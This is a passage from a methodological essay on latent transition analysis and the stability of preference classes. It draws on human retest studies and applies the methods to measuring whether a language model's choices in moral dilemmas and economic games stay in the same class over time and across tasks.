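| First assigned to child-first | 31 | 14 |
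| First assigned to number-first | 14 | 41 |

At face value, 69% of child-first prompts and 75% of number-first prompts stayed in the same class. Both figures are far too low, and the difference between them is an artefact, since the two classes are equally stable.

The maximum-likelihood (ML) three-step method corrects this by fitting the transitions to the assigned classes while holding M fixed. For two occasions the likelihood is

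$$P(W_{i1}=r,\,W_{i2}=r')=\sum_j\sum_k \pi_j\,q_{jk}\,M(r,j)\,M(r',k)$$

This is LTA with the assigned class in place of the four choices and M in place of the profiles. Applied to the table above, it recovers the 90% for both classes.

The BCH method, named after Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars, inverts M instead. In the example, a prompt assigned to the child-first class counts as 1.25 child-first prompts and −0.25 number-first prompts. A prompt assigned to the number-first class counts as 1.11 number-first prompts and −0.11 child-first prompts. Multiplying each prompt's weights for the two occasions and adding up the products over all prompts gives the true numbers of 45 prompts that stayed child-first, 45 that stayed number-first, and 5 that moved each way.

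Nylund-Gibson and colleagues consider BCH robust, particularly for predicting a later outcome from the classes, but they note that negative weights become more likely when the classes overlap. In a small sample, the weights can add up to a negative number of prompts. The ML method cannot produce impossible probabilities, though it may produce an estimate that exactly 100% of members stay in their class when the data are sparse.

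Neither method removes the need for good classification. Ma and colleagues compared the three-step ML method with a joint Bayesian fit on simulated learners who either had or had not mastered each of two skills. They measured how well each method estimated the effects of learners' characteristics on the chance of acquiring a skill. With 200 learners and 6 test questions, the average errors for the two skills were 1.01 and 0.81 for the three-step method and 0.10 and 0.14 for the joint fit. With 600 learners and 30 questions, the errors were 0.49 and 0.38 for the three-step method and about 0.06 for the joint fit.

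In that last condition, though, both methods classified the skills with over 99% accuracy, so classification error is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap may be partly due to the joint fit's priors, which pull effects towards zero; the three-step method had no such priors. For an experiment that measures only how often prompts change class, fitting LTA in one step is simpler anyway.

### Lasting differences that are not classes

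Ordinary LTA assumes that class is the only lasting difference between units. *Latent Transition Analysis With Random Intercepts (RI-LTA)* (Muthén and Asparouhov, 2022) argues that this assumption is unnecessarily restrictive and distorts the transition probabilities.

In a constructed example of this distortion, half the opening prompts raise the language model's log odds of saving the child by 1, whatever class they are in, and the other half lower them by 1. The probability of saving the child is then 0.92 or 0.60 in the child-first class, and 0.54 or 0.14 in the number-first class. A coin toss decides each prompt's class every month, so membership does not persist at all. If an analyst assigns a prompt to the child-first class whenever the model saves at least three children out of four with that prompt, 60% of the assignments agree from one month to the next. With the 87% average accuracy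 from the rescue example, the formula for s then gives an estimate that 68% of prompts stay in their class, when the true figure is 50%.

Muthén and Asparouhov's remedy is a random intercept, a number for each unit that shifts its choices on every occasion:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_{it}=1)}{1-P(y_{it}=1)}=\omega_{kt}+\lambda_t f_i$$

Here ωₖₜ is the log odds of saving the child in dilemma t for an average member of class k. The unit's lasting tendency fᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The parameter λₜ measures how strongly that tendency affects dilemma t, and it stays the same over time. If every λ is zero, the model is ordinary LTA. Otherwise the transition matrix describes movement between classes after removing the lasting differences between units. Garber also describes a version with two types of unit instead of a continuous range, which would fit the constructed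 case exactly.

The effect on real data from people can be large. Muthén (2020), in *What Multi-Level Modeling Can Teach Us About Single-Level Modeling & Vice Versa*, reanalyses the moods of 494 people who said four times, three weeks apart, whether they felt sad and whether they felt unhappy. Muthén (2024), in *Mplus*, does the same for 3,574 children whose reading skills were tested in kindergarten and first grade. These are the probabilities of staying in a class, with the reading figures covering autumn to spring of kindergarten:

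| Class | Ordinary LTA | With a random intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Mood: not sad | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mood: sad | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reading: low alphabet knowledge | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Reading: early word reading | 0.65 | 0.82 |

In ordinary LTA, a person who starts in the "not sad" class has an 80% chance of being in that class three weeks later, compared with 25% for a person who starts in the "sad" class. With a random intercept, the two chances are 69% and 49%. Most of the apparent persistence of mood classes therefore came from some people being generally more cheerful than others. Adding the random intercept improves BIC by 57 points for mood and by 2,889 for reading.

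The random intercept does not always lower the estimates, as the last row of the table shows. It can also change the classes. In data on the dating behavior of about 2,900 young Americans, LTA produced five classes both with and without the random intercept, but only three classes matched between the two versions. An analyst who adds a random intercept should therefore match the classes again before comparing transition matrices.

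*When Is RI-LTA Necessary*, a simulation study presented in April 2026, compared the two versions on more than 648,000 data sets with two or three classes. When lasting differences existed, the random-intercept version generally recovered the true parameters better, especially if units moved often or the classes differed in size. When there were none, its estimates were unbiased and only slightly less precise. Ordinary LTA did well when movement was rare, the classes were distinct and lasting differences were small. Tseng (2024), in *Latent Profile Transition Analysis with Random Intercepts (RI-LPTA)*, similarly found that, for continuous measurements, including an unnecessary random intercept did little harm, but omitting a necessary one biased the transition estimates.

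The April 2026 study warns that the random intercept can remove the very stability a researcher wants to measure, so these results don't make it a safe default. Someone who has tested an opening prompt and plans to rely on it wants to know whether the language model's choices will be similar next month, regardless of whether the similarity comes from class membership or from a lasting tendency. Separating the two matters to someone who wants to know whether the language model has several distinct preference orderings, because a language model with a single utility function, which each prompt nudges by a fixed amount, could look in ordinary LTA like a set of classes with stable members. Fitting LTA both with and without the random intercept, as the study suggests, shows how much of the stability depends on this distinction.

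The random intercept also needs more data. Muthén (2020) recommends more than 1,000 units for ordinary LTA. In limited simulations, the random-intercept version performed well with 1,000 or more units when there were at least three occasions, but it needed over 4,000 when there were only two. In Garber's tutorial version of those simulations, each unit answers five yes-or-no items per occasion, and the two classes differ moderately, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. An experimenter who presents twenty dilemmas per occasion could probably use fewer prompts. Even so, adding a third occasion requires less data than using four times as many prompts.

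The random-intercept version of latent transition analysis (LTA) can still fail to fit properly. *Measuring stability and change in response patterns* analyses a randomized trial with people, and many of the log odds estimated with this version were above 15 or below −15. Log odds that extreme put a probability within about one in three million of 0 or 1, so the researchers kept to ordinary LTA.

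### Movers and stayers

Another possibility is that some units never change class while others change often. The mover-stayer model divides the units into these two groups. Garber's version fixes the stayers' transition probabilities at 1 for remaining in their class and 0 for leaving it, and estimates a separate transition matrix for the movers. If w is the proportion of stayers, the likelihood is

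$$L_i=w\,L_i^{\text{stay}}+(1-w)\,L_i^{\text{move}}$$

Nobody observes which group a unit belongs to, so this is a mixture model on top of a mixture model.

Data from two occasions can't show whether all prompts are equally likely to change class or some never change while others change often. Suppose we know every prompt's class, there are two equal classes, and 86% of prompts are in the same class in the second month as in the first. Every prompt might have an 86% chance of staying in its class each month. Or 72% of prompts might never change, while the other 28% have their class redrawn at random each month, so that half of them land in the same class again. A third month of data can distinguish these cases. If every prompt has the same chance of staying, 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of prompts will be in the same class in the third month as in the first. If only some prompts ever move, the figure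 will still be 86%.

If the first account is right, every prompt is gradually becoming less predictable, but if the second is right, most prompts are entirely dependable and anyone choosing one to rely on needs to identify which. Under the second account, the probability that a prompt is a stayer after three months in the same class is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.25) = 91%.

Stayers and random intercepts can explain the same data, because a person with a strong lasting tendency gives nearly the same answers every time and so looks like a stayer. In the mood study, adding stayers to ordinary LTA lowered BIC from 4,150 to 4,123. Adding a random intercept instead lowered it to 4,093, and including both gave 4,096. In the dating data, adding a random intercept reduced the estimated proportion of stayers from 20% to 9%. An analyst should therefore try both before concluding that some units never change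 class.

### Sessions as the units

When the units are sessions with a language model, the occasions can be blocks of choices within one conversation. An experimenter might present four dilemmas at the start, four after ten turns on another topic, and four after twenty. The parts of the model then have these meanings:

| Part of the model | Meaning for sessions |
|---|---|
| Initial shares | The proportion of sessions whose first block follows each profile |
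| Class profiles | The language model's choice probabilities in each class of session |
| Transition matrix | The probability that a session following one profile in this block follows another in the next |
| Classification error | How often four choices point to the wrong profile |
| Random intercept | A tendency that lasts all session and shifts choices in every class, such as the effect of an early paragraph about protecting the weak |
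| Stayers | Sessions that keep to one profile throughout, perhaps because the language model stated a principle early on |

The assumptions are harder to defend here than for people questioned months apart. First-order dependence is doubtful because the language model processes the whole conversation at every turn. A principle it stated in the first block is still in the text during the third, and could return the model to the first block's profile even after a number-first second block. As in the bullying study, the analyst can test this by adding a direct effect of the first block's class on the third. Stationarity is also doubtful because the text keeps growing, so an additional block may have less effect at turn 30 than at turn 10.

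Copying violates conditional independence. If a session repeats an unrepresentative first answer, the error recurs in every block, and a correction that assumes independent errors will overstate how stable the session's class is. The experimenter therefore needs to set up the controls for copying described earlier, such as blanking out previous answers, before collecting data for LTA.

Sessions that branch from the same saved text share any tendency that text creates, so they are not fully independent. The analyst therefore needs one random intercept for the saved text and another for the individual session. Muthén mentions a multilevel version of the random-intercept model that could include both.

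If an early paragraph seems to be the source of a session's random intercept, the experimenter can delete the paragraph, sample the later choices again, and check whether the session's lasting tendency disappears while its class stays the same. A psychologist cannot test a person's lasting tendency by removing it in this way.

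## What retests of people have found

Retests of people give the clearest evidence on whether preference classes last, because researchers know that the same respondent has come back. The results below are from people, except where language models are mentioned.

### Students retested after three months

Bruhin and colleagues, whose three types of student appeared earlier, examined profiles, shares and membership in one experiment. In February 2010, 200 students in Zurich each made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. In two thirds of the choices, the student had to assume that the partner had just done something kind or unkind. In May, 174 of the students returned and faced the same choices. The researchers dropped 14 of them, whose choices were too erratic to reveal their preferences, and fitted three types to the other 160 separately for each session.

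In February, strongly altruistic students would pay an average of 86 cents to give another dollar to a partner who had less than they did, and 19 cents to give it to one who had more. Moderately altruistic students would pay an average of 15 and 7 cents, respectively. Behindness-averse students would pay to reduce the payoff of a partner who had more than they did, but otherwise behaved roughly selfishly.

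These profiles changed little by May. For example, the weight on a poorer partner's payoff, where 0.5 would mean caring equally about both people, went from 0.46 to 0.49 in the strongly altruistic type and from 0.13 to 0.10 in the moderately altruistic type. Bruhin and colleagues then assigned each student to the most likely type in each session:

| Type in February | Moderately altruistic in May | Strongly altruistic in May | Behindness-averse in May | Stayed |
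|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately altruistic (76 students) | 64 | 7 | 5 | 84% |
| Strongly altruistic (65) | 15 | 48 | 2 | 74% |
| Behindness-averse (19) | 8 | 2 | 9 | 47% |

121 of the 160 students, or 76%, had the same type both times. The row and column totals imply that 41% would have done so by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.58.

Only 47% of the 19 behindness-averse students stayed in that type, and with so few students the 95% interval runs from 27% to 68%. Small classes also have less agreement by chance. Only 10% of the students were behindness-averse in May, so 47% is almost five times what random reassignment would produce. For the moderately altruistic type, 84% stayed, compared with 54% expected by chance. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives 0.65 for the moderately altruistic type, 0.59 for the strongly altruistic type and 0.42 for the behindness-averse type. The behindness-averse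 type is still the least stable, but by a smaller margin than in the raw percentages.

Correcting for classification error would hardly change the 76%, because nearly all the posterior membership probabilities were close to 0 or 1. However, those probabilities are calculated on the assumption that every student fits one of the three profiles exactly. When Bruhin and colleagues estimated each student's preferences separately, students of the same type varied considerably. With 117 choices, even a student whose preferences lie between two profiles will usually get a probability near 0 or 1, and a modest change in behavior can then switch the student's assigned type. Of the 39 students who changed type, 22 moved between the two altruistic types, so some of them may have changed only slightly.

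### A three-year interval

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied a broader population over a longer period. Their 1,731 participants were roughly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland, and 467 of them took part in both 2017 and 2020. In each of twelve tasks, participants chose one of seven ways to divide money between themselves and a stranger. In some tasks they could give up money to increase the stranger's payoff, and in others they could give up money to reduce it.

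Instead of a mixture model, Fehr and colleagues used a clustering algorithm called DP-means, which puts each person in one cluster with certainty. It looks for the clusters that minimize

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in g_c}\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2+\lambda k$$

Here x is a person's list of twelve choices, g_c is the set of people in cluster c, μ_c is their average list, and λ is the penalty for each cluster. The algorithm starts with one cluster and opens another whenever someone's squared distance from every existing average exceeds λ. It then recalculates the averages and repeats until nobody changes cluster. The method requires no assumptions about utility functions or noise, but it doesn't produce the posterior membership probabilities that could be used to estimate classification error.

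Sorting people into three clusters produced the same three types in all four data sets. Inequality-averse people would pay to make payoffs more equal, whether that helped or hurt the stranger. Altruistic people would pay to help a poorer stranger but not to hurt a richer one. The rest mostly maximized their own payoff.

| Cluster | Same 467 people, 2017 | Same 467 people, 2020 | 348 others, 2017 | 916 others, 2020 |
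|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 48% | 45% | 54% | 46% |
| Altruistic | 42% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Predominantly selfish | 10% | 16% | 17% | 24% |

Fehr and colleagues describe the distribution as remarkably stable over time. The order of the clusters is the same in both years, but among the 467 people the selfish cluster grew by more than half, from 46 members to 75.

Their claim of stability over time is about each cluster's profile and its share of people. Their "transition" tables compare people's assignments under three clusters with their assignments under two or four clusters in the same data set, so they don't show how many people were in the same cluster in 2017 and 2020. Because the selfish cluster grew, at most 94% of the 467 people could have stayed in the same cluster, but the shares would be the same if none of them had.

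The two studies also found different classes. Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type and no type that disliked inequality both when ahead and when behind. One reason may be that they tested only students. Another may be that, in the games without a prior move by the partner, their students could never choose an equal split, while Fehr and colleagues' participants always could. Bruhin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 71% of people proposed a 10–10 split when the alternative was to keep 17 and give 3. When the closest option to an equal split was 9 for themselves and 11 for the other person, only 33% proposed it. A class can therefore appear or disappear because the available options have changed, and this could happen as easily with a language model as with a person.

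### Stability as a guide to the number of classes

Bruhin and colleagues fitted two and four types as well as three, and tested whether the estimates were the same in both sessions. The table gives the p-values, and a low value indicates that the estimates changed. The one-class column uses their estimates for a single average student.

| Estimates compared between sessions | One class | Two | Three | Four |
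|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class shares | – | 0.067 | 0.498 | <0.001 |
| Weight on a richer partner's payoff | 0.468 | <0.001 | 0.762 | <0.001 |
| Weight on a poorer partner's payoff | 0.551 | <0.001 | 0.208 | <0.001 |
| Response to kindness | 0.010 | <0.001 | 0.089 | <0.001 |
| Response to unkindness | 0.918 | 0.010 | 0.765 | 0.810 |
| Scale | 0.006 | <0.001 | 0.001 | <0.001 |

The model with three types was clearly more stable than those with two or four, but not perfectly stable. A joint test of whether the types' shares and preferences stayed the same gave a p-value of 0.009, which rose to 0.49 when Bruhin and colleagues left out the response to kindness. The scale also increased in every type, by about half in the moderately altruistic one, so students followed their preferences more consistently the second time. Practice is a likely reason.

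The two-type model was apparently unstable because the behindness-averse minority merged with one group in February and with the other in May. In February, the larger type had 52% of the students, about the same as the strongly altruistic and behindness-averse types combined in the three-type model. In May, the larger type had 64%, which matches the moderately altruistic and behindness-averse types combined. The same thing happened with the 467 people in Fehr and colleagues' study. With only two clusters, selfish people mostly joined the inequality-averse cluster in 2017 and the altruistic cluster in 2020.

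Allowing too many classes can produce classes that are unstable or hard to interpret. Bruhin and colleagues' fourth type split the moderate altruists in two, and the division was not stable over time. Fehr and colleagues' fourth cluster contained one of the 467 people in 2017 and nine in 2020, and its members' choices were hard to interpret.

Instability therefore suggests that the number of classes may be wrong, but a model with the wrong number can still be stable. In the table, the one-class model was about as stable as the three-class model, even though it could not explain why up to a fifth of the students paid to reduce their partner's payoff.

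It is also somewhat circular to choose the number of classes that gives the most stable profiles and then report that the profiles are stable. With a third occasion, the analyst could avoid this by choosing the number from the first two and testing stability on the third. Running the same prompts through a language model a third time is cheaper than recruiting the same people again.

### Predicting choices in other games

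In the May session, the students also played ten trust games. A partner who trusted the student gave up a safe 600 points each. The student could then keep 1,200 points and leave the partner with nothing, or pay a cost to give the partner 900. The cost rose from 0 to 900 points over the ten games. In two further games, students could pay a small amount to reward or punish a partner for an earlier choice. Bruhin and colleagues used the preferences estimated from the main 117 choices to predict behavior in these new games, and measured the share of variation that the predictions explained (R-squared):

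| Predictors | Trust games | Reward and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics alone | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| With predictions from the student's type | 0.349 | 0.267 |
| With predictions from the student's own estimated preferences | 0.343 | 0.251 |
| With both kinds of prediction | 0.374 | 0.302 |

The personal characteristics included personality, cognitive ability, age and income. Knowing a student's type was about as useful as having a separate estimate of that student's preferences, probably because the individual estimates were noisier.

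The jump from 0.059 to 0.349 exaggerates how much the types contributed. A student's personal characteristics are the same in all ten trust games, so they cannot explain why students were less trustworthy when being trustworthy cost more. The type-based predictions take that cost into account, but so would predictions that treated every student as the same average student. Without comparing the two, we can't tell how much of the gain came from knowing the types. The predictions also used estimates from the same session, so they test whether preferences carry over to another game but not whether they last for three months.

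The behindness-averse type's profile was a poor predictor of behavior in the new games. It implied that these students would repay trust only by mistake, but they repaid it about as often as the moderate altruists did. In the games with punishment, both altruistic types punished unkind partners, although their profiles implied they never would. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in the new games. A class can therefore be useful for predicting choices overall but still give a wrong prediction for one of its members in a particular situation.

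Fehr and colleagues compared their three preference types with a single class for everyone. They used preferences estimated from the twelve original tasks to predict choices in other tasks from the same survey, in which one person always had more than the other. Across four data sets, the three types predicted the exact choice 66.5% to 72.5% of the time, and they did better than the single class in each one. Estimating preferences separately for each person gave 67.9% to 70.4%. Picking one of the seven options at random would be right 14% of the time.

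Gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method, reproduced at least 96.8% of the choices they were trained on but predicted only 27.9% to 33.0% of the new ones. In the original tasks, an equal split was always the middle option. In the new tasks, the most equal option was often at one end, so someone who disliked inequality would choose a different position. A utility function can predict that change, unlike a method that has learned to predict the middle option. Language model experiments need test items like these, where repeating an earlier pattern of answers gives the wrong prediction.

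### Fixed profiles or fixed membership

Tran and colleagues surveyed 516 Australians and 710 New Zealanders about hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines in up to three waves during 2020 and 2021. In each wave, respondents made six choices between two vaccines, each available free after a wait or immediately for a fee, and no vaccine. The model had three classes: price-sensitive, impatient and vaccine-hesitant. It gave a separate share to each of the 27 possible paths through the classes:

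$$L_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\pi_{jkl}\prod_t P_j(y_{i1t})\,P_k(y_{i2t})\,P_l(y_{i3t})$$

Here π with subscripts j, k and l is the share of people who were in class j in the first wave, k in the second and l in the third. Unlike standard latent transition analysis, this model allows a person's class in the third wave to depend on their class in the first as well as the second. These shares have 26 free parameters, compared with two for the class shares in a model where nobody changes class.

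The probability of staying in one class throughout was 0.62 in Australia and 0.61 in New Zealand. If people had been assigned to a class at random in each of the three waves, in proportion to the class shares, it would have been about 0.17 in Australia (0.46³ + 0.41³ + 0.13³) and 0.21 in New Zealand. Membership was far more stable than chance would produce, but a model that allowed people to change class still fitted much better than one that didn't. It raised the log-likelihood by 431 in Australia and 564 in New Zealand, with at most 24 extra parameters.

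The estimated path shares imply that 70% of Australians stayed in their class between the first two waves and 85% between the last two. Much of the movement came from the 17% who were impatient in the first wave and price-sensitive in both later ones. Overall, the impatient class shrank from 39% to 24%. Tran and colleagues' Swait–Louviere test rejected stable average preferences, but this kind of movement between classes could have produced that result even if every class profile had stayed the same.

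One of their results looks like a labelling error. They report that 14% of the Australians who answered every wave moved from the hesitant class to a pro-vaccine class, but according to the path shares, only 8% of Australians started in the hesitant class. Their abstract and main table also differ on whether the class with 46% of Australians is the impatient or the price-sensitive one. Wrong labels would not affect the 0.62, because whether someone stays in a class doesn't depend on what the class is called.

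Doiron and Yoo (2019), in *Stated preferences over job characteristics*, surveyed 234 Australian nursing students and junior nurses twice, about 15 months apart, using two question formats each time. One format described three jobs and asked which was best and which was worst. The other described a single job and asked for its best and worst features. Unlike Tran and colleagues, who held the class profiles fixed and let people move between classes, Doiron and Yoo kept each respondent in one of four classes for the whole study and let each class's preferences differ by format and date.

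In the model that assumed everyone had the same preferences, the weights on features other than salary hardly changed in the single-job format. The correlation between the weights at the two dates was about 0.99, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.03. The weight on salary fell by 34% in that format and by 22% in the three-job format. The four-class model gave similar results. In the single-job format, the salary weight fell by roughly 30% in every class, although the drop was clearly significant only in the two classes that put the most weight on salary.

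Using both formats at both dates helped to separate a change in preferences from an effect of the question. Respondents gave salary less relative weight in the single-job format at both dates, which suggests that the format had a lasting effect. The decline over time appeared in both formats, so neither format alone can explain it. But the survey offered a wider range of salaries the second time, $900 to $1,500 instead of $800 to $1,250. If respondents judged a salary by its place in the range, the wider range would reduce the estimated weight by about 13%, which could account for part of the decline.

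The formats also differed greatly in scale. Doiron and Yoo estimate that the variance of the noise was about 50 times as large with three jobs as with one, so the scale was about a seventh as large. Anyone comparing raw weights would have seen what looked like a huge change in preferences. The same crossed design would work for language models, with each opening prompt followed by both question formats at each checkpoint.

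Neither study fully tests persistence. Tran and colleagues' model might have recorded a drift in a class's profile as people moving between classes, and Doiron and Yoo's might have recorded such moves as a change in the profile. Bruhin and colleagues avoided both problems by fitting each session separately, which they could do because they had 117 choices from each student.

### Who comes back

Retests are usually voluntary, so the people who return may not be typical. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* (2016) describes a survey about food technologies with a retest six months later. Preferences were very stable among those who returned, but these people had chosen more consistently in the original survey than those who did not. Their results therefore overstate how consistent the whole population would have been.

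A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half the population are careful respondents, 85% of whom would be in the same class on a retest, and half are careless respondents, 55% of whom would be. Across the whole population, the figure is 70%. If 80% of the careful respondents return for the retest but only 40% of the careless ones do, 75% of those retested will be in the same class.

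Bruhin and colleagues found no sign of this problem, but their check was weak. They compared average preferences and scale among the 160 students with those among 183 students from the first session, but the 183 included the same 160, and the other 23 could hardly have changed the averages. The 76% agreement also excludes 40 of the original 200 students, 26 who did not return and 14 whose choices were too erratic. If the classifications of those 40 had matched only at the chance rate of 41%, agreement among all 200 would have been 69%. Three types still gave more stable profiles than two or four when Bruhin and colleagues put the 14 erratic students back.

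Tran and colleagues lost more people. Only 202 of the 516 Australians and 315 of the 710 New Zealanders answered all three waves, and the analysis had already excluded people who rushed through the first survey. Dropping out was not significantly linked to refusing vaccines. This makes it less likely that dropout distorted the estimated size of the hesitant class, but people who dropped out could still have been more likely to change class.

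An experimenter can retest an AI system on every prompt, whereas some people don't return for a retest. But dropping prompts that led to refusals, unreadable answers or uncertain class membership can still cause the same bias as losing those people. A fair retest would keep those prompts in the total and show how the result changes under different assumptions about them.

### Checks within a single survey

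Some tests of reliability do not require retesting people. *Assessing the Validity and Reliability of Latent Class Analyses*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Bridges, Schuster and colleagues, proposes a four-part taxonomy. Reliability covers whether the classes agree with simpler scores and reappear in separate halves of the sample. Internal validity covers whether class membership is related to relevant attitudes. Triangulation compares the classes with what respondents wrote in their own words, and external validation compares them with other traits that theory links to the preferences.

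Bridges and colleagues applied these tests to a national survey about using genetic data from HIV to track its spread. They found two classes, one mainly interested in using the data (63%) and one mainly interested in protecting it (37%). Results from split samples correlated at 0.99, and the classes correlated at 0.98 with simple scores. People who wanted to use the data were also more comfortable with the practice and more optimistic in general.

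Split samples show that the classes do not depend on which respondents were surveyed. But both halves answered the same questions at the same time, so the 0.99 is not evidence that the classes would last or that respondents would stay in them. The agreement with simple scores is even weaker evidence if the scores come from the same answers. For language models, splitting the prompts into halves is a sensible first test, and a class that fails it is hardly worth tracking over time. Comparing the classes with the model's written reasoning would be a form of triangulation.

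### Where the comparison with people breaks down

All the retest studies assume that a person belongs to a single class throughout a session or wave, so their classes describe differences between people. Chawla and colleagues' mixture instead describes variation among a single language model's answers, with a new class drawn for every comparison. The human equivalent would be one person with several preference orderings, and none of the retest studies tested whether such orderings persist. The retest studies are more relevant to experiments in which each prompt or persona is a unit and gives many answers.

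The human figures are also poor benchmarks for language models. Between tests, students gained practice, some nurses graduated, and vaccine respondents lived through lockdowns and changes in their work and health. A language model whose weights and prompt stay the same goes through no comparable changes, so 95% agreement after a month would not show that its preferences are more durable than a student's. People may also remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, which a language model in a fresh context cannot do.

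In small classes, the share of members who stay is hard to estimate precisely, for both people and models. If the true share is near one half, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred members. For a class that contains a tenth of a model's prompts, the test needs about a thousand prompts, with enough choices from each to classify it reliably on both occasions.

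## Following classes across decision domains and wordings

Most of the retests of people repeated the same questions. A language model's preference class should also stay the same when the decision domain changes, such as from rescue dilemmas to hospital cases, and when the old dilemmas are reworded. A new domain has no earlier choice probabilities to compare with, so the main test is whether units that shared a class still do. Rewording leaves the dilemmas themselves unchanged, so both the class profiles and the membership should stay the same.

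### Two tasks in one session

In a constructed example, each session starts with free writing. The language model then faces four rescue dilemmas and one hospital case, in which it gives the last bed to a younger or an older patient. The rescue choices come from two equally large classes with the usual profiles of 0.8 and 0.3. The hospital choices also come from two equally large classes, which choose the younger patient with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, so the younger patient gets the bed in 60% of sessions on average.

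If the rescue classes and the hospital classes are unrelated, 60% is the best prediction for every session. If every child-first session also belongs to the hospital class that favours the young, the rescue choices improve the prediction:

| Times the session saved the child | Share of sessions | Probability of child-first class | Predicted probability of choosing the younger patient |
|---|---|---|---|
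| 0 of 4 | 12% | 1% | 40% |
| 1 of 4 | 22% | 6% | 42% |
| 2 of 4 | 21% | 37% | 55% |
| 3 of 4 | 24% | 84% | 74% |
| 4 of 4 | 21% | 98% | 79% |

In sessions where the system saved the child at least three times, it would choose the younger patient 76% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. A hundred sessions are enough to detect this 29-point gap, because its standard error would be about nine points. If only three quarters of the sessions belonged to the corresponding hospital class, the gap would halve, and the experimenter would need about four hundred sessions to detect it.

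The percentage of correct predictions is a less useful measure. Always guessing "younger" is right 60% of the time, and using the rescue choices raises that to only 66%, even though every session keeps its class. Knowing each session's class for certain would raise it to 70%. An analyst should therefore calculate the highest accuracy a persistent class could produce before calling an improvement small.

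### The joint model

A joint model uses all the choices at once. Let πⱼₖ be the share of sessions that belong to rescue class j and hospital class k, with profiles P for the rescue dilemmas and Q for the hospital cases:

$$L_i=\sum_j\sum_k \pi_{jk}\prod_t P_j(y_{iAt})\prod_t Q_k(y_{iBt})$$

A and B stand for the two tasks. The analyst fits this model three times, with different restrictions on the shares:

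| Version | Restriction | Free share parameters with two classes per task |
|---|---|---|
| One shared class variable | πⱼₖ is zero unless j and k are the same class | 1 |
| Separate, unrelated class variables | πⱼₖ is the product of the two class shares | 2 |
| Separate, related class variables | None | 3 |

The unrestricted version contains the other two as special cases. If it fits no better than the shared version, membership carries over completely. If it fits no better than the unrelated version, there is no sign that membership carries over. The shared version fixes some shares at zero, the lowest value they can take, so the usual chi-square distribution doesn't apply. The analyst should simulate the likelihood ratio's distribution. Each hospital class needs several cases per session, because one choice per session isn't enough to identify its profile.

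The number of classes must come from separate fits to each task. Two classes per task give four combinations, and a single class variable with four classes can reproduce any mixture of them. If the shared version could add classes freely, it would therefore fit well even if the two tasks were unrelated.

If a task has only one class, there is no class membership to predict. Chawla and colleagues found one ordering for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes in Gemma 4 31B, so its joke ordering could not be inferred from its moral choices. The shared version also leaves the hospital profiles unconstrained. It can show that the same sessions stay together, but comparing their preferences across the two tasks requires attributes or anchor items that the tasks have in common.

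### Other links between the tasks

The language model could also copy its rescue answers into the hospital cases. Running the two tasks in separate branches after the free writing prevents this. Running them in sequence as well would show how much of the link between the two sets of answers comes from the model seeing its earlier answers. Half of the sequential sessions should start with the hospital cases.

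The opening prompt, such as the one that mentioned a kindergarten, could also produce the link between rescue and hospital choices. A session's rescue choices would then predict its hospital choices better than the overall average does, but only because they indicate which prompt the session had. To check this, the analyst can shuffle the hospital choices among sessions that share a prompt, so that each session's rescue choices are paired with another session's hospital choices. If the predictions are just as good after shuffling, the class depends on the prompt rather than the session.

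A lasting tendency that varies by degrees, like the random intercept in latent transition analysis, is harder to rule out. Longer tests help. With twenty rescue dilemmas, a session in which the system saves the child 14 times and one in which it does so 18 times both belong to the child-first class with near certainty. If only class matters, the system should choose the younger patient equally often in both sessions. If it does so more often in the session with 18, differences within the class also carry over.

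### Evidence from economic games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether choices in one game predict choices in another. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each play three games against a scripted partner with a known rule. In the public goods game, players contribute tokens that benefit both of them. In the collective-risk dilemma, they contribute to avoid a possible loss. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a stock that can collapse. The choices also affected an environmental score, separate from the money.

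All three games therefore have outcomes of the same kind, and Abels and colleagues used one utility function for them (apart from a constant factor):

$$U=\theta_m\big[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\big]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E$$

X is the language model's own payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The three main weights are on money (θₘ), inequality and the environment, and θₐ is the fraction of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff. The absolute values of the main weights add up to 1, so a separate parameter measures the scale. Further parameters allow for short-sighted planning, repeating the last action and choosing at random.

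The researchers wrote 24 personas that described what to value, added a control condition without such instructions, and used 500 scenarios per game. They fitted parameters separately for each combination of language model, persona and game, then used the parameters from one game to predict choices in another. These predictions usually matched the exact action at least as often as a benchmark that followed the persona's intended preferences perfectly. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions for all three language models.

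However, a perfect planner is a different benchmark from the overall average. Parameters from another game reflect habits that all the personas may share, such as how often the language model chooses at random, so they could beat a perfect planner without containing anything specific to the persona. A stricter test would compare these parameters with the average behavior in the new game and with parameters from a different persona.

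The estimated weights contain information about the persona. Across personas, the estimated weights from one game correlated with those from another about as strongly as the intended weights did, and generally more strongly for inequality. But the prompts for both games contained the same instruction, so much of this consistency may only mean that the language model followed it twice. The recurring departures from the instructions are more interesting, but they could also come from the prompt, because each persona had only one wording and the language model may have misread it the same way each time.

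Some preferences did not carry over well. For the persona that was supposed to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

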